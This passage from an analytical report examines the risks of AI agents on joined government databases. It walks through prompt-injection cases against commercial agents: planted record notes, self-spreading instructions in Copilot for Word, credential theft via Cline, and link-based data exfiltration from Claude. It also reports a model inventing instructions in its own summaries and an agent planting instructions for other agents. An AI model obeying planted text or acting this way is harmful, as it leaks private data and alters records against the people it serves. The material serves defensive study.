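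The fourth premise may not follow from the third. A model with no built-in boundary could still learn one so reliable that attackers rarely find an exception, and some models released in 2026 come close in some settings. But defences have often looked better before attackers began searching for exceptions. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, describe twelve published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. When other researchers tailored attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

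Narisetty and colleagues accept that the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data, but reply that software around it can. A program that checks each tool call, such as the mandatory access control system SEAgent, does not rely on the model to recognise an attack. David C also recommends such safeguards, so the two positions are closer than the NCSC's headline suggests.

Even so, software that blocks the suspension tool after the agent reads a letter solves only part of the problem. It can't guarantee that the agent summarises the letter accurately, because the model that writes the summary has read the planted text. If the summary recommends a suspension and a caseworker carries it out, the attacker has succeeded without the agent using any action right.

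### Who can write into government records

OpenAI's guide for security managers advises them to ask which low-trust inputs can influence an agent's plan or its choice of tools. For joined government databases the list is long, because many records begin as something that a member of the public, a company or another office wrote:

| Writer | Where the text enters | Who might plant an instruction |
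|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | Explanations on returns, attached documents | Someone hoping to avoid an audit |
| Benefit applicants | Forms, letters, medical evidence | Someone with a weak claim |
| Tipsters | Online forms and messages, often anonymous | Someone with a grudge against a neighbour |
| Regulated companies | Product applications, safety reports | A company that wants a favourable summary |
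| Other agencies | Copied tables, including text from their own public | Anyone who can write to the other agency |
| Staff and agents | Case notes, summaries of earlier runs | An insider, or an attacker whose text an agent copied |

Some of these routes already lead to language models. ICE uses a model to categorise tips, and FDA's Elsa is gaining access to a platform that holds companies' submissions.

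The type of field matters as much as who fills it in. A database can reject anything in a date field that isn't a date, which leaves no room for an instruction. A name field has room for a short instruction, and a comments box or scanned letter can hold almost anything. An agency could start assessing its exposure by listing the free-text fields its agent can read and who can fill in each one.

Joining databases lets planted text reach more systems. Before the join, planted text in an address record could reach only the address register's own software. On the platform, a search may return the same text alongside tax returns, and a model that reads it may have tools for changing benefits. The official who decided years ago to allow free-text delivery notes in the register had no reason to consider these risks.

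Agents can also write injections. Willison describes a July 2026 security test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to get malicious code accepted, partly by planting instructions for other programming agents in a bug report.

### Stored injection

In a stored injection, the planted text stays in a database until an agent reads it. At the benefits agency, someone could plant text in a letter sent in March and have no further contact with the agency. In October, the nightly search could read the letter while checking payments, using a service identity with statewide rights. The attacker wouldn't need to know when the search runs. Nobody at the agency would connect the October run with the March letter unless the platform recorded the source of everything the agent read.

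Reco, a company that sells security software, tested this on a customer-records agent in Salesforce's Agentforce, running Anthropic's model Claude Fable. The testers planted a false internal note in the record of a potential customer. The agent had standing instructions to treat the contents of records as passive data and to flag any instructions it found there. A user then asked for help with an ordinary follow-up message. The agent followed the planted note and searched for an unrelated company's deals, telling the user that it was checking for an existing deal.

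Reco's test closely resembles the situation of an agent on a government platform. The text was in an ordinary record, the agent had permission to run the search, and the explanation sounded helpful. Reco sells security products, and one success does not show how often such an attack would work. But the test does show that telling a model to ignore instructions in records is not enough by itself.

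Planted text can also spread. Willison describes an attack by Håkon Måløy on Microsoft's Copilot for Word. Hidden instructions in a source document made Copilot alter the document it was drafting and copy the instructions into it. The new document could then affect the next one, even without the original. Microsoft had 144 days to respond before Måløy published, but no mitigation yet covered the whole class of attack. At the benefits agency, an agent that copied part of a letter into a case note could spread an injection the same way, and the note would look like the agency's own work.

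Instructions can also persist in the summaries that replace older text during a long run. OpenAI found a model in training that added invented instructions to a summary of its own work, with no attacker involved. According to Willison, the behaviour was extremely rare, had no visible effect on the task and came from a training run that OpenAI did not use for its released model. The case still suggests that an agency shouldn't trust a summary just because its own agent wrote it.

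### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect private records and send them to the attacker. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three is missing.

A data-integration platform is designed to give the agent private data, and much of the text the agent reads comes from the public. The practical defense is therefore usually to block the routes by which data could leave. OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, for example, limits network requests that could carry data to an attacker, but it doesn't stop planted text from affecting an answer.

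It is hard to list every way an agent can leak data. Anthropic allowed a page-reading tool in its Claude chatbot to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, to stop attackers from getting private data sent out as part of a web address. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following the links. Anthropic has since removed the tool's ability to follow such links.

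The invented agency could have a similar gap. If pensioners can read their case notes online, a planted instruction could lead the agent to write another person's income into the attacker's case notes. No data would leave the agency's network until the attacker logged in and read the notes, so a filter on outgoing traffic might treat the login as an ordinary visit.

Blocking the routes by which data can leave does not stop an attacker who wants to change a record rather than read one. That attack requires only untrusted text and an agent with permission to change records. The hidden sentence about bank details would work without any outside connection, and the payment system would send the money in the usual way.

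### Three flaws in commercial agents

Willison's log of disclosed flaws includes three whose causes could easily recur on a government platform.

The first was in Cortex, an agent from the data-platform company Snowflake. A user asked it to review a public collection of code, and text planted in the description led it to download and run an attacker's program. Cortex let some commands run without human approval because they normally just display files, but it missed a second command nested inside a permitted one. The security company PromptArmor reported the attack, which no longer works. A benefits agency could make the same mistake by approving a tool because its name suggests it only reads data.

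Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let the agent send email to its user's own inbox without approval, in effect treating these messages as internal. But the messages could display images from outside servers, so opening one sent a request to a server that an attacker might control. That request could include links for downloading the user's files.

An attacker exploited the third flaw before it was fixed. Cline, which makes a programming tool, used an agent to sort bug reports that anyone could submit. The agent couldn't reach the credentials for publishing new versions, but it shared a store of temporary files with a nightly process that could. The researcher Adnan Khan found that an attacker could write a bug-report title that led the agent to alter those files, and could then use the altered files to steal the credentials. Cline did not deal promptly with Khan's report, and an anonymous attacker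 published an altered version of the product. The altered version only installed another program, although the attacker could have done much worse.

The same thing could happen at the benefits agency if a chat agent with few rights writes notes and a nightly agent with statewide rights reads them. Limiting the first agent's rights would not help much if the second one trusts those notes.

All these cases involve commercial products. They show how planted text can get past controls that government platforms may also use, but they are not evidence that anyone has attacked a government platform this way.

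### How often attacks succeed

The largest set of results comes from a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 injection attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specific harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final message. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A planted marketing message leads the assistant to mark a notice about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

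About 3% of the attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably more resistant. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that every model failed at least once and that attacks developed against the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. An agency that keeps an older model to save money may therefore be exposed to attacks developed against newer ones.

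Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which tool call they needed to cause. Someone writing to a benefits agency would know much less, so the rates do not predict how often real letters would succeed. But an outsider could learn some of this information from published manuals or the agency's replies to earlier letters.

The competition's models are now at least a generation old. Developers publish newer results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests at release. The figures below come from accounts of those cards in VentureBeat, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026):

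| Model and month in 2026 | Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Programming, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Operating a screen, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Operating a screen, by the 200th attempt | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Using a web browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | General test by the security company Gray Swan, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
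| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Attacks typed directly into the chat | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, August | Attacks in content that agents process | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% |

How often prompt injection succeeds can depend more on the setting than on the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a programming environment and failed most often when it operated a screen. In a public challenge that Willison describes, about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts by email to extract a secret from an assistant running the same model, and none succeeded. For GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks in outside content succeeded about 75 times as often as attacks in the chat. An agent on a government platform reads mostly outside content, so a low success rate for chat attacks is weak evidence that the agent is secure.

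Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests in which attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would have been 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates are lower, probably because attacks nearly always fail in some scenarios and soon succeed in others. A benefits agency can't easily limit how many letters it receives, and an injection stored in a single letter may get repeated attempts if the agent reads it every night.

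If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers, however, don't choose attacks at random. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, reports that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but that attacks succeeded far more often when testers developed new ones for it.

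Progress has been quick but uneven. Opus 5 scored 2.0% on the Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. But Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and criticised the card for putting this finding under a reassuring headline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, describes it as the company's most robust model so far on an external test of injections in outside content. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) discusses another version, which Anthropic had released by November. An agency that changes models this often needs to repeat its tests each time, with its own tools and records.

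### Detecting attacks and training models to resist them

A detector is a program, usually another model, that looks for planted instructions before the agent reads a text or acts on it. It is easy to add to an existing system. The simplest kind searches for known attack phrases. David C warns against this approach because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A more flexible detector still has to tell a real request from an attack, for example in a letter that asks the agency to stop someone's pension.

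Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a detector that reviews actions instead of incoming text. In its "auto mode", a separate model decides whether each proposed action fits the user's request. Trajectory Labs tested it with 72 injection scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's 2026 models. Soon afterwards, Johann Rehberger published an attack on auto mode and reported that it worked 80% of the time. In some runs the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the detector blocked the command. Willison's account includes a reader's correction that the agent never followed a planted instruction but ran code that loaded a malicious file. The two results are therefore compatible, but an agency would suffer the same damage from either kind of attack.

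Training can make the model itself better at resisting planted instructions. *CoER* (2026) trains an agent and an attacker against each other. The attacker can plant text several times during one task and adapt to what the agent has done. The agent then learns from examples in which another model completed the task without following the attack. In tests across seven areas of work, the success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 41.3% to 0.2%, while the rate of safe task completion rose from 39.6% to 76.2%.

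These results are much better than those of older training methods once attackers adapted to them, and the agent also completed more tasks. Part of the increase in completed tasks presumably comes from how completion was measured, since a task that ended in a successful attack would not count as safely completed. The attackers in the experiment were programs, so a person with a new approach might do better. Training has a practical advantage for a benefits agency because it needs no labels or rules for each tool, but the agency would depend on its model supplier to do it.

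### Lowering the agent's rights after it reads untrusted text

David C describes an "attractively simple" rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. This is meant to ensure that planted text can do no more than its author already could.

The rule extends the formula for effective rights. If *U* is what the caseworker may do, *A* is the agent's scope and *W* is what the writer of the text may do, the agent's rights after reading become *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *W*. A pensioner may change their own address, so an agent that has read the pensioner's letter could still make that change but could not act on a neighbour's claim. If the agent then reads a letter from a second pensioner, its rights shrink to what both writers may do, which may be nothing, so the agency would have to start a new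 run for each letter.

The rule could prevent attacks like a recent one on Instagram. According to Willison, attackers took over prominent accounts by asking Meta's support assistant to link the accounts to a new email address. They used no hidden text. An assistant with only a stranger's rights could not have changed the address, whatever the attackers asked.

The rule would also prevent useful work. An anonymous tipster has no right to search government records, so an agent that read a tip could not look up the person it concerned, even though the agency probably wanted an agent for that purpose. The person who proposed the rule acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*. SEAgent is less strict because it blocks only certain paths from untrusted text to sensitive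 tools.

An agency can recover some of the lost usefulness by dividing the work. One model reads the letter and fills in a fixed form with the type of request, a name and a date. A second model or an ordinary program, which never sees the letter, acts on the form. A date field can't carry an instruction, but the date may be false, so the agency must check the facts separately.

### Keeping untrusted rows out of the prompt

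A database can apply a similar restriction before any text reaches the model. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, present FlowGuard, a language for rules about how data may flow through a query. Their rule against prompt injection works in four steps:

1. Every row has a "sanitized" field, which is false by default for anything that users or agents write.
2. A checking procedure, such as a pattern test or a human review, can change it to true.
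3. When the agent sends a query, FlowGuard rewrites it so that the database also checks this field on every row that contributes to the result.
4. The database drops any result that depends on an unchecked row.

The fourth step covers joins. If the benefits agency's agent asks for pensioners with their latest letters, an unchecked letter removes the whole joined result, even if the pensioner's own row has passed its check. The agent never sees the letter, so the attacker's wording can't affect what the agent does.

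FlowGuard is a poor fit for tasks that require reading letters. A pattern test can confirm that a field contains only a date or a claim number, but no simple pattern can establish that a page of prose contains no instruction. If staff have to read each letter first, the agent saves them little time. FlowGuard is more useful for the nightly search, which needs dates, amounts and identifiers and could work without free text.

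Summers and colleagues tested only FlowGuard's speed. It added almost no delay to most queries and was far faster than systems that record full provenance for every result. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) extended the method to five database engines, again with almost no slowdown. The newer version can also block a join between two sets of records unless a consent record exists, which would help an agency that lets staff read both sets but not combine them. But it checks one query at a time, so it would miss an agent that fetched the two sets separately and combined them in its prompt.

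### Separating the plan from the text

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, lets a model read untrusted text but prevents that text from changing the agent's plan. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts. A "privileged" model writes the plan from the user's request alone. A "quarantined" model reads the untrusted data but has no tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against the rules before running it.

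Suppose the caseworker asks the agent to add the new address in a pensioner's letter to the claim. The privileged model writes a plan to extract the address and then submit the change. The quarantined model reads the letter and returns "22 Station Road". The interpreter records that this value came from the letter and checks whether a value from that source may go into this pensioner's address field. A hidden instruction to change a neighbour's bank details has no effect because the plan has no step for doing so. If the letter gives a false address, CaMeL may still submit it, depending on the rules.

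Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence. No attack of the kind CaMeL addresses succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens, so the agency's bill for running the model could nearly triple. CaMeL's creators showed that information can still leak indirectly, through side channels, even when the interpreter checks each value.

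Fixing the plan in advance works less well when the next step depends on what the agent reads. If the caseworker asks the agent to "deal with this letter", the right plan depends on whether the letter is about an address change, an appeal or a death, but the privileged model has to make the plan before the letter is read. AgentDyn, a harder set of tasks, tests agents in such situations. For example, the agent may have to fetch a verification code from an inbox that also contains a planted advertisement.

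### Blocking a tool call and explaining why

*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026), from the FlowGuard team, applies FlowGuard's method to whole runs. Its software stores every prompt, tool request and tool result as rows in a database. When the model requests a tool call, the software treats the request as a proposed new row and checks it against rules about where its values came from. At the benefits agency, a rule could require any new account number to come from the claimant's own verified form.

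If the request breaks a rule, the software blocks it and tells the model which rule it broke and which tables contain acceptable values. The model must then resubmit the request as a query that takes the value from one of those tables. The query lets the software check the value's source directly, which it could not do if the model typed the value again.

Summers and colleagues compared this design with nine others on AgentDyn, using the open model Qwen3 235B. The design completed 61% of tasks, and no attacks succeeded against it. Six of the others, including CaMeL, two detectors and a system of privilege rules called Progent, stopped most attacks but completed few tasks. The remaining three, including a third detector, completed many tasks but stopped few attacks.

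The agent finished more tasks when the software explained the violation. When the software ended the run at the first violation, task completion fell by 36.2% compared with no defence. When it allowed another attempt but gave only a general warning, completion fell by 10.5%. With the specific explanation, completion rose by 6.5%. All three versions stopped nearly every attack, so the choice affected only how much work the agent finished. Agency staff are likely to ask for a control to be removed if it constantly ends legitimate work.

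| Design | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Three detectors, on AgentDyn | Few with two of them, many with the third | Few with two of them, many with the third |
| Training with *CoER* | 0.2%, down from 41.3% | 76.2% completed safely, up from 39.6% |
| FlowGuard's database rule | Not tested | Not tested |
| CaMeL, on AgentDojo | None of the kind it addresses | 77%, compared with 84% undefended |
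| Environment Steering, on AgentDyn | 0% | 61%, slightly more than undefended |

The rows come from different tests, so small differences between them mean little. Environment Steering's zero also depends partly on a language model. In AgentDyn, a single document can contain both the information the agent needs and the planted instruction, and a rule about sources can't separate them. For those cases, a model checked whether the text contained instructions aimed at the agent. This check is a form of detection and might fail in the same way.

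The rules also came from a language model, which wrote them for each task after seeing the user's request and the available tools. The researchers corrected a small set by hand to use as examples. On AgentDojo, rules that were too strict made one model, Kimi K2.5, complete fewer tasks. A benefits agency would face requests that no rule covered, and it would have to decide whether the agent should stop or continue in those cases.

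#### Testing against an attacker who knows the rules

Most of these results come from fixed collections of attacks, the same kind of test that made the twelve broken defences look strong. Narisetty and colleagues argue that checks outside the model need to be tested against attackers who know how the checks work. They ran a small test of this kind on Progent, using a 7-billion-parameter model as the agent. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they designed by hand to get around Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time.

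That is only weak evidence that fixed rules are harder to get around than a detector, because Narisetty and colleagues used a single attack template on a weak model and did not try the automated methods that broke some of the earlier defences. An attacker who can't override a rule may still look for a harmful action that it permits, such as entering a plausible but false address.

Defences that track the source of text also depend on correct labels, as SEAgent does, and most trust whatever the user types. If a caseworker pastes a paragraph from a letter into the chat and asks the agent to handle it, the software labels the paragraph as the caseworker's own words, and any instruction planted in it carries the caseworker's authority. The agency could reduce this risk by adding a button that attaches the letter as a document, so that its text stays labelled as the letter writer's.

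## Wrong answers without an attacker

An agent can stop the wrong person's pension even if every letter and form it reads is honest. Suppose the nightly search at the invented benefits agency reports that a pensioner died in March and has received four payments since, but the pensioner is alive. The mistake could have arisen in the query, in the matching of records, in a source database or in the agent's own wording. The caseworker would see much the same sentence each time, but the agency needs a different control to catch each error:

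| Error | How it could happen here | Control that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong query | The agent searches a "date of death" column that refers to the claimant's spouse | Test questions with known answers, and a second count by another route |
| Wrong match | The death belongs to someone else with the same name and birthday | The stored match score, and a comparison of both original records |
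| Stale or false source record | The registrar entered the death under the wrong person and corrected it after Sunday's copy | The date of the copy, and a source outside the platform, such as the pensioner |
| Invented statement | The agent writes that a relative confirmed the death by phone, but no record mentions a call | Software that compares each stated fact with the rows the agent read |

A check for one kind of error can make another look more convincing. If the death register is wrong and the agent repeats the error, software that compares the agent's answer with the register will find that they match. Errors may also spread further on a platform that joins datasets. Athni warns that with HALO, the FDA's data platform, a mistake in retrieving or combining data is no longer confined to one query and can affect the rest of a review.

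Checks of voters' citizenship have combined two of these errors, stale data and faulty matching. SAVE, the Homeland Security system whose overhaul a court vacated in June, first checks Social Security's citizenship data, according to emails excerpted in beSpacific's *A Federal Tool to Check Voter Citizenship Keeps Making Mistakes*. PolitiFact explains that this data goes stale because the Social Security Administration has relied on people to report a change of citizenship voluntarily and in person. If the data shows a non-citizen, Homeland Security searches other databases, where it can be hard to find and match all of one person's records. Better matching software would fix only the matching errors. The immigration agency told PolitiFact that when SAVE flags people who say they are citizens, the agency manually checks for inconsistencies before returning the results.

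A match can also rest on too little evidence, even if it is probably right. Before the IRS gave ICE taxpayers' addresses, it used a script to compare ICE's list with its own records by taxpayer number or by address, according to FedScoop. In about 90% of the matches, the IRS matched the number and disclosed an address without confirming that ICE had supplied the taxpayer's address, according to a judge's ruling quoted by Law & Crime. Tax law requires the request to include the address. This requirement can also help catch errors, because a mistyped number can belong to a stranger, and a second identifier may be the only sign of the mistake. The government has appealed, according to JURIST (2026).

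### How often agents get the query right

Researchers measure the first error with text-to-SQL benchmarks, which test whether a model can turn an ordinary question into a database query. The problem looks nearly solved on the established benchmarks. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) reports a top score of 96.7% on Spider 2.0-Snow, up from 23.8% when that benchmark was released, and 82.4% on BIRD, where people score 93.0%. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) describes a system that scored 94.15% on Spider 2.0-Snow using a curated layer of definitions between the model and the tables. A well-kept ontology could help a government agent in a similar way.

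These scores are hard to interpret because the answer keys are unreliable. Tomitsuka and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 62.8% of the reference queries released for Spider 2.0-Snow and 52.8% of those in a smaller version of BIRD. A system that answered every question correctly would not match many of those keys, so a very high score may come partly from repeating the annotators' mistakes.

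Newer tests are closer to the work of a government agent, and the results are much lower:

| Test and month in 2026 | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Data Agent Benchmark, March | 104 questions, each across several databases | 57% correct on the first try |
| EntSQL, June | 1,066 questions, most of which depend on an organisation's private rules | 15.9% correct |
| Argo-Bench, October | 210 tasks at a simulated company, many ending in an action | 34.8% solved |

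The Data Agent Benchmark most closely resembles a joined platform. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) took public datasets, split each one between different database systems and deliberately damaged the fields that link the parts. In the dataset on US federal spending, contract numbers contain letters in place of similar-looking digits, and a contract's value might appear as "1.5M" or in words. GPT-5.5, the best model overall, answered half of the spending questions correctly on the first try. With five tries at every question in the benchmark, it got at least one right answer about 70% of the time, but an agency would not know which answer was right.

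The agents usually found the right tables. Among completed runs with wrong answers, the agent carried out a sound plan incorrectly in 57%, chose a plan that could not have worked in 31%, and used the wrong data in 11%. These shares are approximate because a language model sorted the errors, and a human reviewer fully agreed with 20 of 30 labels. In one case, an agent searched medical records for the word "male", also found it inside "female", and recorded the wrong sex.

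The agents also missed damage that nobody had told them about. When Ma and colleagues withheld the hint about the contract numbers, Gemini 3.1 Pro never discovered the problem in the spending data and returned wrong answers. It made 23 tool calls per run, compared with 49 when it had the hint. A caseworker might take the shorter run as a sign that the question was easy.

*EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can apply rules that it could not have learned in training, such as how a company defines revenue. Each system received a long document containing the rules. The best one, Anthropic's Claude Code, answered 15.9% of the questions correctly, or 21.4% when experts had picked out the relevant rules in advance. On a sample of 212 questions, human experts scored 46.2% with the full document and 84.0% with the selected rules, compared with 14.6% and 20.3% for Claude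 Code. The test is hard, since even experts failed more than half the questions with the full document, but the selected rules helped them much more than they helped Claude Code. A benefits agency has many such rules, including which kinds of income count towards a claim and over what period.

#### Agents that act on what they find

Argo-Bench is the only one of the three tests in which agents act on their findings. It simulates a food delivery company with 81 million orders and 235 tables, and it scores actions, such as banning an account, by their consequences. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 14 models tested.

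One task depended on who was a member of the company's discount scheme on a given day. When a member's card was declined, the benefits stopped seven days later, but the contract remained on record for weeks. Twenty-four of the failing runs relied on the contract dates. The three successful runs reconstructed membership from the billing history and checked it against orders that had received a member's discount. A benefits agency could easily have the same problem if a claim is still marked "active" for weeks after the entitlement has ended.

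In a fraud task, the agents had to separate storefronts that colluded with customers on false refunds from careless kitchens whose regular customers had real complaints. With the most reasoning effort, Opus 5.5 found 98 suspicious storefronts and froze payments to 26, all of them fraudulent. With slightly less effort, it found the same 98 storefronts and froze payments to all 98. In 11 of 16 runs by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on the widest searches, the agents caught all ten target groups but also froze payments to 50 to 71 innocent storefronts.

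In another fraud task, GPT-6 Astra trained statistical models on the company's past removals of couriers for theft, and treated every courier who had not been removed as honest. But 254 of the 456 couriers whom the company had warned and kept were thieves too. Astra's models predicted the company's past decisions well, but Astra caught none of the 78 thieves it was supposed to find. A benefits agency that trained a search on its own past fraud cases would risk missing the same kinds of fraud its investigators had missed.

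#### What the tests leave out

Tomitsuka and colleagues work for TextQL, which sells data agents, and several of Ma's colleagues work for another supplier. Neither group's results make the agents look good, so commercial bias in the agents' favor is not an obvious worry. The simulated company's data is tidier than most real data. Consultants who reviewed it said it differed from their customers' systems most in lacking contradictory and abandoned tables. Tomitsuka and colleagues say their results compare agents with one another and do not estimate how an agent would perform on a real company's data.

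The Data Agent Benchmark has no access rules and no tasks that involve changing a record. *GROUND* (2026) similarly criticizes the older benchmarks for not scoring compliance with row-level security or required filters. An agent could get full marks for a correct total calculated from records the caseworker has no right to see.

An agent should decline to answer a question when the data doesn't contain the answer. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) includes such questions along with deliberately dirty values. A benefits agency could build its own small test, with a few hundred questions that its analysts have already answered and some that can't be answered from its records. It would need to repeat the test whenever the model, the tables or the rules changed.

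### Why half the flags can be wrong

Even a very good search can produce mostly wrong flags if the thing it looks for is rare. Of the 2 million people on the benefits agency's platform, suppose 2,000 are truly ineligible for their payments. The search finds 95% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else:

| | Ineligible | Eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,900 | 1,998 | 3,898 |
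| Not flagged | 100 | 1,996,002 | 1,996,102 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,998,000 | 2,000,000 |

About 51% of the flags are wrong. The proportion of correct flags is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of people who are ineligible, *s* is the share of ineligible people the search finds, and *f* is the share of eligible people it wrongly flags. Here the proportion is 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.000999), or 48.7%.

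A supplier could truthfully advertise this search as 99.9% accurate, because it classifies all but 2,098 of the 2 million people correctly. A program that never flagged anyone would be slightly more accurate, with 2,000 mistakes. The agency should therefore ask what share of flags are right and how many ineligible people the search misses.

The share of flags that are right also depends on which group the agency searches. If 1% of people were ineligible instead of 0.1%, about 91% of the flags would be right with the same software. Excellent results from a pilot on suspicious claims are therefore weak evidence of how well a search of everyone would work.

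A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. A second check that cleared 90% of the wrong flags and mistakenly cleared 2% of the right ones would leave 1,862 right flags and about 200 wrong ones. But if it reads the same merged record, it will confirm most of the wrong matches. Asking the pensioner is therefore a much stronger check than asking the agent to reread the same data.

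The same arithmetic applies to voter checks. Texas ran more than 18 million registrations through SAVE, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). If the system wrongly flagged one registered citizen in 10,000, counties would have to investigate about 1,800 citizens. County officials confirmed that some of the flagged voters were citizens.

### ICE's claim of an 80% success rate

ICE has offered a rare public figure for how well a data-integration platform works. Elliston, a senior official, said that Palantir's technology had raised the agency's success rate in locating targets from roughly 27% to nearly 80%, according to Latin Post's *ICE Agents Now Have Access to Data on 20 Million People* (2026), which relays reporting by 404 Media. Elliston was speaking at a border security trade show in Phoenix, where officials were much more talkative than they generally are with journalists, according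 to 404 Media's *ICE Agents Have List of 20 Million People on Their iPhones*.

A success probably means an arrest at the location the system suggested. If so, the old system succeeded a little under 30% of the time, and the new one still fails about one time in five. The figure measures only whether officers found the person, so arresting someone who wasn't deportable would count as a success if the address was right. It also leaves out what happened to people living at the wrong addresses.

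The two percentages may not be comparable either. If officers now visit only the addresses with the highest scores, the success rate would rise even if the addresses were no more accurate. The figures were reported without the number of visits, the period or the counting method, so a change in which addresses officers try could explain none, some or most of the improvement.

A higher success rate can also come with more mistakes. Elliston said that research that used to take hours now takes 10 to 15 minutes. Suppose officers once made 1,000 visits a month with a 27% success rate and now make 5,000 with an 80% success rate. Failed visits would rise from 730 to 1,000 a month.

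Court testimony from an officer identified as J.B. suggests that the scores for individual addresses need caution too. J.B. was describing an app that appears to be ELITE. "The app could say 100 percent, and it's wrong," J.B. said, according to The Daily Beast, adding that officers still do their own checks. If some addresses with a score of 100% are wrong, the score is not a true probability, and an agent that treated it as one would be too confident.

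### The script that reviewed Veterans Affairs contracts

In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at the cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote a script that used language models to decide which contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and published its investigation that June. The script, which was not an agent, made one pass through each contract to extract details such as its value, and a second to decide whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could do without it. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts as munchable.

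The script gave about 1,100 contracts a value of $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica calls these values hallucinated, but according to its analysis of the prompts, the model sometimes copied an irrelevant number from the page, and the script sometimes gave it an outdated version of the contract. A better model would not have fixed the second problem. Correct values were available in a public spending database. Even without that database, counting repeated values would have revealed that something was wrong, since 1,100 contracts are very unlikely to be worth exactly the same amount.

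The more serious fault was in the prompt. It included an instruction to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but no explanation of how the VA works or which contracts the law requires. The script also gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document. The model flagged internet service for VA offices as too far removed from patients. It also flagged the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely, after extracting no details from the contract. The reason in its output was that, without evidence of a medical purpose, the contract met the criteria for cancellation. An instruction to return "cannot tell" when details were missing could have prevented the second error.

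Lavingia acknowledged mistakes and said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He said that VA staff corrected the wrong values and that no contract was cancelled without human review. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent" and said that employees, including contracting experts, review each decision several times. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. This overlap does not show that the script caused the cancellations.

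The public record improved only a little afterwards. The VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts. Democrats on the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs counted 655, according to a later ProPublica report, and two senators complained that the VA's list was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies". VA officials declined to say whether they would keep using the script. The script's short reading limit came from an older model that the VA already had under contract, and experts told ProPublica that other OpenAI models could process more than 50 times as much text. A newer model could therefore read whole contracts, but someone would still have to define what counts as essential.

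### Elsa's invented studies

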